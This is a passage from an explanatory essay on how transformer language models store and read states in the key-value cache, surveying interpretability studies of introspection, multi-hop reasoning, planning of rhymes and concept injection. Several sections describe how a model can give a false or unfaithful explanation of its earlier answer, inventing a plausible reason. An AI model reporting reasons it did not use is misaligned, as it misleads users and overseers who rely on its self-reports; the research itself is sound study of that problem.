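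The channel is also unavailable while the model processes the user's message. In columns 84 to 94 the next token is already there, so the program doesn't use the output at the top of those columns. If the late layers work out something about the question "Why did you choose (B)?", column 95 can get it only by attention, in an equally late layer. When the explanation begins, the only tokens of its own that the model has received back are "(", "B", ")" and the marker that ends its turn.

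Once the model starts to write, the channel opens again, which can make up for having few layers left. Suppose the explanation so far is "Because the", and the next word could be "expert" or "day", as in "the day on Saturn is short".

1. In layer 25, the column of the word "the" reads a trace of the expert's influence from column 81's h^24.
2. Seven full layers remain. They don't have to produce an explanation, only to raise the score of "expert" above that of "day".
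3. The sampling code picks "expert", and the word enters the bottom of the next column.
4. From layer 1 of that column, the model can look up the sentence about the expert, find which option the expert favoured, and continue with "favoured it".

Information from the late layers about the decision has now returned to the bottom of the network, reduced to one word. All later columns can process that word with their full 32 layers. Each further word extends the chain, so an explanation of 50 tokens can involve up to 50 × 32 = 1,600 layers in sequence, although only one token passes from the top of each column to the bottom of the next.

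The same mechanism works just as well for a false explanation. If the model picks "day" in step 3, the later columns can use their full depth for an account of Saturn's rotation. Each new column can still read the trace in column 81 again in layer 25, but the trace now competes with the words already written, which favor a different explanation.

Researchers who want to know what a model reads from its cache therefore try to measure it before any feedback occurs. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues fix the opening words of the reply as "The answer is" and record only the probabilities for the next token, so the model can't reason about anything it has written itself. A longer reply may be more accurate, but it is harder to tell how much of that accuracy comes from the cache.

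Tirosh and colleagues list what a model loses because so little information can pass from higher layers to lower ones. Lower layers cannot use a result first computed deep in an earlier column, so the model must recompute it at a lower layer or do without it. The model also cannot carry several possible continuations forward at full depth, since the sampling code picks one.

### Can a feed-forward model look back?

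Some people argue that a language model cannot introspect on its past states even in principle. They say that a transformer is a feed-forward network, in which each column runs once from bottom to top and no layer sends anything back to a lower one. In their view, the computation that produced an answer is over by the time the model explains it, and only the text remains. They say the cache only saves time, because the program could rebuild it from the text.

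A later token can read the states stored at earlier tokens, even though no layer sends anything back. "Feed-forward" means that information never travels in a circle, and column 95 can read what column 81 stored without breaking that rule because it comes later. vgel and colleagues call it a common misconception that language models have no persistent state between tokens, and note that recomputing the cache makes no difference to the model. janus concludes that it is wrong to describe the architecture as preventing models from introspecting on earlier internal states.

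Others who share this view make an exception for the last few layers. The layer rule supports this exception, although the last layer differs from the three before it. No later column can use attention to read what layer 32 adds in column 81. A later column can read what layers 29 to 31 add, but then has at most two full layers left to use it.

A later column has no record of the activations inside earlier columns' feed-forward blocks. It could recompute them if it had the same input, because each block is shallow and its input determines its output. Layer 12 in column 95, for example, has the same feed-forward weights as layer 12 in column 81, and it runs just after attention has brought in values computed from column 81's h^11. But those values contain only part of h^11, and column 95 mixes them with its own contents, so the two blocks will rarely get the same input.

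Some of the disagreement is about the word "introspection". *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a report of an internal state that is accurate, is causally connected to that state, and could not have been made by an outsider without special access. The layer rule does not prevent a model from meeting that definition. A stricter definition might require a process to observe itself while it runs. The nearest thing in a transformer is a high layer reading what lower layers have just added in the same column, and that would not help the model explain an answer given 14 positions earlier.

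The in-principle objection therefore fails for everything up to h^31. Whether a particular model uses this access is a separate question, as janus also says. Training would have to produce attention heads that read the right cells at the right layers, and later layers that turn the contents into words. Sceptics doubt that training does this, because ordinary training doesn't seem to reward a model for describing its own states accurately.

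Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that an altered earlier state can take many layers to visibly affect a model's answer after later tokens are first able to read it. They used a Qwen model with 64 layers and added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first part of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it had noticed an injected thought. Under the layer rule, the columns of the later question could read the first altered states in about layer 22, with some 42 full layers left. But the logit lens showed no clear move towards "yes" until about layer 48.

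The model may have read the altered states early and needed the layers in between to turn them into an answer, or it may have read them late, after interpreting the question. The logit lens cannot distinguish these cases because it shows information only once the state resembles a word in the vocabulary. A researcher would have to block attention from the later columns to the altered cells, one layer at a time, and see at which layers this removes the "yes".

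Researchers also don't yet know how much information a column gets from a cell it reads. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) find that large open models can detect that something unusual has happened in their processing even when they cannot reliably identify the injected concept. In the planet conversation, a model like that might detect that something other than astronomy had influenced its answer without being able to name the expert.

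## Does information that arrives late go unused?

In the 32-layer model of the planet example, column 95 has at most seven full layers left to process anything that first appears after layer 24 in column 81. That may be too few to put the information into words, depending on how much processing this takes. The limit affects an explanation only if the late layers compute something the explanation needs.

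### Two-hop questions

The best-known evidence for a limit of this kind comes from *Hopping Too Late* by Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024). They gave models incomplete sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete this one, a model has to find the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono, before it writes a word. The name Lennon is therefore never fed back into the bottom layer as a token.

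The researchers built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each model, they removed questions it could answer by a shortcut, such as completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono. They then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it answered correctly when asked about each fact separately.

The researchers looked for Lennon using Patchscopes, a method that makes a model describe one of its own hidden states. They gave the model a prompt that lists names with short descriptions and ends in "x", and replaced the hidden state of "x" with the one they wanted to examine. If the model continued with Lennon's name, they counted that state as containing him. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate entity (here, Lennon) first appeared at the last token of "Imagine", on average at layer 8.9 when the model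 answered correctly. The answer first appeared at the last token of the prompt, on average at layer 13.5.

Biran and colleagues suspected that the failures happen when a model identifies Lennon at a layer above those that hold the fact about his spouse. To test this, they used a method called back-patching. They recorded the hidden state at one layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the state at the same position in a lower layer, so that earlier layers could process it. This corrected between 32 and 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

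| Model | Layers | Entity first appears: correct answers | Entity first appears: failures | Repaired at "Imagine" | Repaired at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

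These rates come from a lenient test, which counts a question as repaired if any pair of layers works. A 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs, and some may work by chance. The often-quoted 66 per cent comes from Pythia 6.9B, where the entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the correct answers, so lateness can hardly be the main cause of that model's failures.

The last token may instead have read the state of "Imagine" too early, before that state encoded Lennon. In five of the six models, information reached the last token at lower layers in the failures than in the successes. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Biran and colleagues used a looser test for critical information in the failures.

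Information can also arrive too late before the last third of the layers. In all six models, when the model answered a question correctly, the answer first appeared around the middle layer or earlier. A model can therefore fail with about half of its layers still to run, if the layers that could look up the missing fact have already run. The number of remaining layers sets only an upper limit on what a later column can do with information, because those layers must also be able to use it.

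Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, doubt that models use more depth for longer chains. They compared questions with different numbers of hops and maths problems of different difficulty, with 20 examples at each level, and found no sign that the harder ones relied more on higher layers. A model could still do two steps in order within its first half, as the averages from Biran and colleagues suggest. But if a model does not rely more on higher layers when a task needs more steps, it probably won't do so for an explanation either.

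### What the upper layers compute

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. In most places this did little damage, and the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their prediction accuracy. From these and other tests they propose four stages, with blurred boundaries:

1. The first layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names.
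2. The layers up to about the middle build up features of the text, such as facts and sentiment, with little progress towards the next token.
3. From about the middle, the model turns these features into predictions. Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common, and are most common at about 85 per cent of the depth.
4. In the last few layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber them.

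If this is right, the late layers of column 81 work mainly on the letter the model is about to write, which appears in the transcript anyway.

Csordás and colleagues tested more directly whether later tokens use what the upper layers compute. They gave school math problems to Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a random position in the text and at every earlier position, then measured how much the computation changed at later positions. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed it a lot, while skipping one in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The upper layers were still important for predicting the next token at their own position.

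*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) repeats the test with models that generate protein sequences and also finds that skipping later layers usually has only a minor effect on the computation that follows. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the more layers a model has, the less each one changes the hidden state on average, so extra layers may do much the same work in smaller steps.

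The skipping test is the best available evidence that little is lost in the late layers, but it measures what models do with ordinary text. A maths problem contains no question about an earlier choice, so solving it doesn't require a later column to read information about that choice. The result therefore doesn't rule out that a later column could read late states when a user asks about an earlier choice.

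In multiple-choice questions, the next token is the answer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) tracked the ranking of the answer letters through the layers of four models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the first half of the layers, the letters A to D rose to the top of the ranking. In the second half, the models switched between them before settling on one.

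Researchers tested this with activation patching. They took the state from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" and inserted it while the model was answering a question with the options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted the state in a low layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it from about the middle layer upwards.

This finding can be true even if, as Wong and colleagues argue, the model chooses an option early and attaches the letter near the point of output. Gupta and colleagues tracked letters, so their ranking would not have shown a preference for Saturn that the model had not yet linked to "B". If both accounts are true, the preference forms at a low enough layer that a later column has plenty of layers left to use it, and what happens late is mostly the conversion into a letter.

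### What the written letter leaves out

The late layers can still contain information that the answer lacks, such as which token was the runner-up. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which the top token often settles before the last layer, while the later layers keep adjusting its lead and the order of its competitors. At position 81, the late layers might determine that (A) was close behind (B) and that (C) and (D) had no chance, but the text shows only the "B".

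A reversal in the late layers also doesn't show in the text. Lad and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model can move from a correct token to an incorrect one in its final layers. Suppose "A" leads at position 81 up to layer 28, and neurons in layer 29 then lower its score so "B" overtakes it. Column 95 can read the older state, h^28, in layer 29 and the newer one, h^29, in layer 30. It could in principle detect the difference, but would then have only two full layers left to express it in the output.

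If the reversal happens in layer 32, column 95 can only read h^31, where "A" is still ahead even though the written answer is "B". Random sampling can produce the same mismatch, so the stored state alone would not show whether "B" came from a late reversal or from sampling.

A model's reports of its earlier confidence have a similar problem. Lad and colleagues found that predictions in some of the Pythia models sometimes became less certain in the final layers. If layer 32 lowered the probability of "B" from 80 to 60 per cent, the cache would hold only the states from before that correction. A model that estimated its earlier confidence from those states would report too high a figure.

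These losses affect answers to "Was it a close decision?" more than answers to "Why did you choose that?" Neither a runner-up nor a late correction is a reason for the choice, although mentioning either could make an explanation more honest.

### States that a model can put into words

A more direct way to test the step from few layers to no words is to identify the states that a model can express and see where they are. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from a small change to a hidden state at layer l and position t. The change spreads through the layers above and alters the final state in that column and in later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes how. The researchers averaged this matrix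 over a thousand texts and many pairs of positions:

- average effect: J_l = mean of ∂h^L(t′)/∂h^l(t), over texts and positions with t′ ≥ t
- readout: lens(h^l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h^l))

W_U is the output matrix. The readout ranks the words that a state makes the model more likely to say, now or later, in an average context. The logit lens is the special case in which J_l leaves the state unchanged. The two methods give similar results in the last several layers, but the logit lens is less reliable in earlier layers.

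The J-lens also gives a direction in the hidden state for each word, and the researchers can add, remove or swap these directions. Typically no more than 25 are strongly active at once, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the hidden states.

In one experiment, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". The researchers replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" at every position, and the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely words in 88 per cent of trials.

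Because the lens is built from effects on words, it should find states that affect words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also used vectors for whole concepts, which they obtained without the lens. They split each vector into a part that the lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation but succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder when scaled to the same strength.

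The researchers also added a direction for a concept such as "lightning" to the tokens of the user's message, and wrote into the model's reply that it had detected an injected thought. In most trials, the model then named the right concept. The word was not in the transcript, so the model must have read the concept from the cache. The test shows that a later token can name such a state, but not that the model would have noticed it unprompted, because the researchers supplied the claim of detection.

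In an experiment similar to the planet question, the model chose between A and B. The prompt listed earlier choices, the last of which was A, and described the last outcome as happy or sad. It asked the model to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with one character. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Exchanging the two plans changed the answer from A to B and from B to A. In this case, the basis for the letter was in a form that the model could put into words, at layers between 38 and 79 per cent of the depth.

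In a 32-layer model, this range would be roughly layers 12 to 25. A later column could then have between 6 and 19 full layers left to use such a state. In general, the readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switch to the token that the model is about to write. When the model had to think about citrus fruit while copying a sentence that contained "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" in several layers in between, and the rest of the copied word in the last few. So the states that would be useful in an explanation mostly come before the last few layers.

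### Intermediate steps and longer concepts

In newer models, the same method confirms the order of steps that Biran and colleagues described. For the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the matching answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, so the intermediate word was not simply another form of the answer.

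Opus 4.5 also worked through "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" in order. The number 21 ranked first in the readout at about 71 per cent of the depth, 42 followed about 8 per cent later, and 49 came first only in the final layers. Activation patching experiments found the same order. This is one sum in one model, but it is evidence that upper layers can build on intermediate results.

A single-word readout misses many of the concepts that an explanation might need. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, extended the J-lens to phrases. In their example, the model has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", it first has to identify the object as a black hole. At layer 24 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, the original J-lens shows only "black" from "black hole", in eighth place.

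Gong and colleagues have the model complete such first words into candidate phrases. They then run each phrase through a fixed prompt to get its vector and compare that vector with the original state. The correct phrase ranks first in the example.

The researchers tested five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 2,400 questions with hidden intermediate concepts. The right concept was among the top ten entries in at least one of the middle layers for 36.6 per cent of questions, and for 54.5 per cent with a different underlying lens. A comparison method that works from a fixed list of phrases reached 21.7 per cent. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, the rate rose to between 80.2 and 98.8 per cent, depending on the model and the lens. Most failures therefore occurred because the method had not proposed the right phrase, so we can infer little from them about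 whether the state contained it.

In one pair of puzzles, a model answered "Noor is the youngest" both times, although one puzzle contradicted itself. The readout for that puzzle included "contradiction between the statements", so the model's middle layers had apparently represented the problem even though its answer ignored it. If a user then asked how the model had reached the answer, the cache would hold this important information, which the text left out, at a depth where a later column could still process it considerably. A researcher can read it there, but the experiment does not show that the model would mention it.

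### Used without being ready for words

The task matters as well as depth. Gurnee and colleagues showed models passages with lines of similar length. When a model only had to continue the text, it broke the line at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model had to state the length, the lens showed numbers at twenty positions in one passage. The model answered 46, and the same replacement changed its answer to 65.

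The model used the line length in both cases, but it held the length in the form that the lens detects and that reports depend on only when it had to report the number. The expert's influence on the planet answer could be like the line length when no report was needed, strong enough to change the choice but never in the form that reports depend on. An explanation could then miss the influence even if it appeared at layer 12.

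Models can evidently convert such information if they are told early enough that it will be needed. In another test, the researchers placed a question before a passage. When the question was which part of speech would come next, the word "adjective" appeared in the readout while the model read the passage. When the question was only what the next word would be, "adjective" never appeared, even though the model chose an adjective.

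In the planet conversation, the user asks "why?" after the model has answered, when columns 1 to 83 can no longer change. Columns 84 to 95 would have to do the conversion themselves, using whatever the earlier columns happened to store.

### Repeating a result and working out its cause

The number of layers needed to use late information depends on what the user asks. Suppose the user asks which other option the model considered, and the state at position 81 shows "A" as the runner-up from layer 28 onwards. An attention head in layer 29 of column 95 could copy this into its own column and raise the score of "A" there. The copied state would already be close to the form that the output matrix reads. Biran and colleagues found something similar when they inserted late states into another prompt. The model almost never named the intermediate entity unless they inserted the state after the final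 layer, where the output matrix reads it directly. One or two layers may therefore be enough to repeat a late result.

Longer words don't make this much harder. Gupta and colleagues found that for three-token answers, Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers, needed about 27 layers on average before the first token appeared among its predictions, but only about 20 for the second and 12 for the third. Once the first token has been fed back in as input, the model needs fewer layers to complete the word.

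To answer why, the model has to identify the preference for Saturn at position 81, find what produced it, and select the words for that cause. Each step depends on the one before, as in a two-hop question. If each took about 8 per cent of the depth, like the step from 21 to 42 in Opus 4.5, it would need two or three layers of a 32-layer model. Seven layers would then allow two or three steps, but the last few are normally used to predict the next token, and facts that the model needs may be available only in earlier layers.

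A cause comes before its effect, so if the expert's opinion moved the model towards B, information about that opinion must have entered the computation before the preference changed. Suppose it first appears in column 81 in layer 14. Column 95 can then read it in layer 15, with 17 layers left, even if "B" becomes the leading answer only in layer 24.

But finding the opinion at position 81 does not show that it affected the answer. The model might have copied it there and chosen B for another reason, and the attention weights that would show how strongly the column drew on it are gone. Column 95 could detect the change itself, for example if Jupiter leads in the states below layer 14 and Saturn leads in those above. To do so, it would have to keep what it read at the lower layer until it reached the higher one, compare the two, and connect the difference with the expert, all in the layers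 that remained.

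## What do earlier tokens store that later tokens use?

Column 95 would need fewer layers if an earlier column had already computed and stored the result it needs. In Li's order-status experiment, models stored a decision this way. They kept acting on the old status after its keys and values had changed, because later cells held results already computed from it. Li calls these cells notes, and tests in the rest of the study where they are and what they contain.

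### A refund request with one changed word

In Li's example prompt, the model is a support agent for an online shop. One line gives the customer's account role as "verified_admin". Under one rule, the agent must carry out requests from verified admins, but must pass any request from a "suspended_user" to another team and do nothing else. After thirty irrelevant rules and a list of tools, the customer asks for a refund, and the model has to write its next action. The account role takes up two of about 958 tokens.

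Li then changes the role to "suspended_user" and compares four versions of the cache:

| Cache | Cells of the account role | Cells after it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| stale | old | old | 0 by definition |
| field-only | new | old | close to 0 in most models |
| full-downstream | new | recomputed | 1.0 |
| oracle | new | from a fresh prefill | 1 by definition |

Recovery measures how far a cache moves the model from the old decision to the new one. If D is the lead of the new action over the old one at the last position, then:

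recovery = (D − D_stale) / (D_oracle − D_stale)

The 1.0 in the third row is mainly a check on the method, because recomputing everything from the role onwards produces the same cache as a fresh prefill. The second row is more informative, since replacing only the field's own cells recovered almost nothing in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but 0.137 in Mistral-7B. Li puts the field's own share of the decision at under 1 per cent, which fits Llama and Gemma but not Mistral.

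The original cells matter more when the model has to look up an attribute almost word for word. In that type of task, replacing the field's cells alone recovered 0.25 to 0.63. Models seem to use the original cells when a task requires the source's wording, and to rely on later cells when it requires something derived from the source.

### A conclusion or a copy?

To test whether the later cells simply hold a copy of the account role, Li kept the role the same and changed one word in the rule, the name of the role that requires the agent to pass the request on. This reversed the right action. Moving the later cells from one prompt to the other transferred the whole decision (a recovery of 0.998 to 1.009 in three models), while moving only the changed word transferred none of it (−0.007 to 0.007).

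A copy of the role can't explain that result. A copy of the changed rule word could, but another of Li's tests makes that unlikely. Across the four combinations of role and rule, neither word alone determines the right action. A linear classifier only takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, so it should fail if the state merely stores the two words separately. Li's classifier found the right action in the later columns, so the model had probably combined the words by then.

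Li also replaced the later cells with cells from a prompt that called for the opposite action, leaving the role and the rule unchanged. The models followed the inserted cells almost completely, with a recovery of 0.98 to 1.02.

Most of this effect comes from a few positions. Li ranked the later positions by their effect and moved only the top eight, which recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision in two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Moving eight random positions recovered at most 0.035. The positions with the largest effect were often punctuation at the end of the rule and words in the final instruction. In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, on the order-status task, eight random positions recovered about half of the decision, so the conclusion was less concentrated there.

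### Early writing, late reading

The conclusion appeared in the later columns many layers before the model settled on an action. Li's classifier could find it at a relative depth of 0.31 to 0.39, while the last column's preference reached its final direction at 0.73 to 0.77. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, that is about layer 10 and layer 23.

The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Li used a trained classifier to measure one end of it and the logit lens to measure the other, the decision. A trained classifier can detect information in almost any form, including forms that the logit lens misses.

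But a separate test also points to late reading. Li replaced the outputs of individual attention heads in the last column and measured the effect on the decision. In Llama-3.1-8B, twelve of the 1,024 heads together recovered 0.78 of the decision, while twelve random heads recovered almost nothing. The strongest head was in layer 26 and gave 0.46 of its attention to one of the positions that held the conclusion. In Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, twelve heads recovered 0.72 to 0.82 of the decision.

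Early writing is encouraging for explanations, because a conclusion that is present after layer 10 leaves a later token up to two thirds of its layers to use it. But the heads that Li found read the conclusion late, because the task only required choosing an action. To explain its answer, the model would need heads that read the same cells earlier, or it would have only the few layers above Li's heads in which to use the conclusion.

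The study's tests of the mechanism use models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, often with only 12 or 18 prompts. Li, the sole author, invented most of the prompts for the study. The prompts always end in an action, so the results don't show whether a model would mention a stored conclusion if asked about it.

### Why training produces such storage

Nobody programs a model to leave useful results in its cache. The training objective encourages it, as Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, explain. During training, each column i has a loss ℓ_i, a penalty that grows when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. Training lowers the sum of these losses by following its gradient, which indicates how a small change to each weight would affect the sum. If θ_i stands for the weights as column i uses them, the gradient is:

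∇ℓ = Σ_i Σ_(j≥i) ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i

The terms with j = i improve column i's own prediction. Later columns read column i through attention, so there are also terms with j > i. These change what column i computes so that later columns predict better, even if the result doesn't help column i's own prediction.

A later column might also use something that the earlier one computed only for its own prediction. Wu and colleagues call this breadcrumbs, and they call storing information for later columns pre-caching. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models without the terms for j > i. Later columns in these models can still learn to read earlier states, but training never adjusts an earlier state to help them.

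The first experiment used a task that rewards pre-caching. Each column receives a random number x. Usually the model only has to repeat it, but sometimes it must add up sin(10x) for the ten previous numbers. A two-layer model can hardly compute ten sines in one column, so it does best if every column computes its own sine in advance. With ordinary training, the model learned to do this. When 30 per cent of cases required the sum, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. It still computed the sines in advance when only 1 per cent of cases required the sum.

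The result was much weaker on ordinary text. A 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's architecture had a loss of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. A model that couldn't read earlier columns at all had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of looking back, so most of what this small model stored for later tokens was a by-product of predicting the immediate next token.

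The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but for this test the researchers only continued training finished models, on texts of 64 tokens. Today's models are far larger, so pre-caching may well matter more in them.

The same gradient terms show why a model might store its conclusions more reliably than its reasons. Text that follows an answer usually agrees with it, so making the conclusion easy to find improves predictions in later columns. Storing the true cause of the answer improves those predictions only if the training text depends on that cause. If the training text contains a person's explanation of why Saturn has the shortest day, training makes column 81 better at supporting that explanation, whatever made this model choose Saturn.

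### A rhyme planned at the line break

Earlier tokens can also store information about words the model has yet to write. In *Future Lens*, an early test of this, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took a single hidden state from GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model, and inserted it into an unrelated prompt. They hoped, for example, to recover "New York City" from the state at the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in". With a prompt trained for this purpose, they could predict tokens beyond the next one with more than 48 per cent accuracy at some layers, compared with about 20 per cent for a guess based only on the preceding token. The middle layers worked best. But they tested only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly, and a state that favours "New" could make "York" predictable without any planning.

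A 2025 Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku offered stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the supposed plan. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that the model's next line ended with "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", it ended with "a powerful habit". A feature here is a pattern of activity, extracted by an auxiliary network, that tends to represent one concept.

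The features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers inserted a planned word in a sample of 25 poems, the model used it 70 per cent of the time. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, notes that the intervention worked only at the line break. The researchers found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model often plans this way, but not always.

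Later researchers looked for the same thing in open models and often found that the line break held information about the rhyme that the model didn't use. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three model families. In the largest model of each, a linear classifier could predict the rhyme much better from the state at the line break than from the tokens after it. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, which read the rhyme from the last word of the first line each time they used it.

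In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the rhyming word changes the rhyme up to around layer 30. After that, replacing the state at the line break changes it instead. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 account for about 90 per cent of the effect at the line break. About half the model's layers come after these heads, so later tokens can still use what the heads copied to the line break.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between Gemma2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the Gemma model, a feature for words rhyming with "light" was also active at the line break after the first line, but not at the one after the second line, which completes the rhyme.

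| Model | Did changing the line break change the rhyme? | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | yes | Anthropic |
| Gemma 3, 27B | yes | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 3, 1B to 12B | no | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 2, 9B | yes | Maar and colleagues |
| Gemma 2, 2B | no | Jacopin |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | no | Ma and Rui |
| Llama 3, 1B to 70B | no | Ma and Rui |

Size alone doesn't explain this pattern, since Gemma 2 succeeds with 9 billion parameters and Llama 3 fails with 70 billion. It is also hard to tell which position holds a plan. Jacopin first reported replicating the Anthropic result in two small models, then corrected this in July 2026. In those models, the last token of the prompt controlled the rhyme, and changing the line break had no effect.

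Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a stored word counts as a plan only if it also shapes the words leading up to it. Their simplest test uses the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of five Qwen3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" reliably. Suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening them often corrected the article in cases where the models had failed. In couplets, the same models often identified a rhyme early but rarely shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it.

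How far ahead a model stores information also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar stored information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths stored much more about distant ones.

### Knowing what but not why

A later column can use a stored conclusion without reading the steps that led to it. Li took the later cells from a prompt with different inputs but the same correct action and inserted them into the original prompt. The decision moved by only 2 to 4 per cent of the distance between the two actions, so how the model had reached its conclusion made almost no difference to its choice of action.

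In the planet conversation, suppose the model has stored "Saturn is the answer" by column 80, either because of the expert's opinion or because it recalled the planets' spin speeds incorrectly. If the stored conclusions are as interchangeable as Li's, reading the conclusion alone at column 95 doesn't reveal which cause produced it. The model can then draw a reason from its general knowledge, such as that Saturn spins very fast, which is consistent with either cause.

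The information used to reach a conclusion may still be stored near it. Li's classifiers found both the account role and the conclusion in the same later column, even though the decision depended only on the conclusion. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, found intermediate steps at other positions. They tested models that can generate both text and images, using questions such as "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" The models answered "Africa" without mentioning an elephant. The researchers then inserted hidden states from the question into a request for a picture and had the model generate an image from them.

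In all five models, the state at the last word of the description (here "animal") produced the unnamed object for at least two thirds of the questions. Just before the answer, the object was mostly gone. In one model with 28 layers, it appeared for 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 and for none at layer 27. A later column would find "Africa" at the end of the computation, but it could find the elephant in the column of "animal". The test has only sixteen questions, and a picture of an elephant doesn't prove that the model used the elephant to answer.

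A model that finds both a reason and a conclusion still needs the connection between them. Another of Li's experiments suggests that later columns have trouble making a connection that no earlier column has stored. One line of a text stated which setting governed a request, and another gave that setting's value. When Llama-3.1-8B had processed the two lines together, its decisions agreed with those from a normal prefill 76 per cent of the time. When it had processed them in separate blocks and Li then joined the caches, agreement fell to 46 per cent, even though the last column could read both lines.

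The model in that test had to decide at once, whereas it has many tokens to work with when it explains an answer. Li found that Qwen3-8B relied on a stale conclusion and ignored a changed field when it answered directly, but always followed the changed field when it reasoned in writing first, because it then reread the field. A model explaining the planet answer could reread the expert's sentence in the same way. However, it would then be working out the answer again, and the new derivation may differ from the original one and might even lead it to conclude that Jupiter was right.

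Whether a stored conclusion counts as a reason depends on which word the user asks about. In the couplet, the planned "rabbit" helped determine the words before it, so a model asked why it wrote "starving" could give a true reason by reading the plan at the line break. If the user asked why it had planned "rabbit", the model would have to read what came before the plan, namely the carrot and the sound of "grab it".

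## Can a model report a state that was placed only in its cache?

If a model reports that it wrote "starving" because it planned to write "rabbit", it may have read the plan it stored in its cache at the line break, or it may have inferred that plan from the finished couplet. A model computes its cache from the text, so the two sources normally agree.

Concept injection makes them disagree. The researcher adds the vector v of a concept such as bread at chosen positions i:

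- h^l(i) becomes h^l(i) + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection. The transcript stays the same, but from layer l+1 upwards the cells at those positions hold something that the text doesn't contain. If the researcher stops adding the vector before asking about it, later columns can read it only from the cache. Rereading the transcript would restore the model's own states and erase the injected one.

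To get such a vector, Lindsey recorded the hidden state just before the reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for the same request with other words in place of "bread". In his best-known experiment, he told Anthropic's Claude models that he might inject a thought and asked whether they noticed one. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought and named it correctly in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never reported an injected thought.

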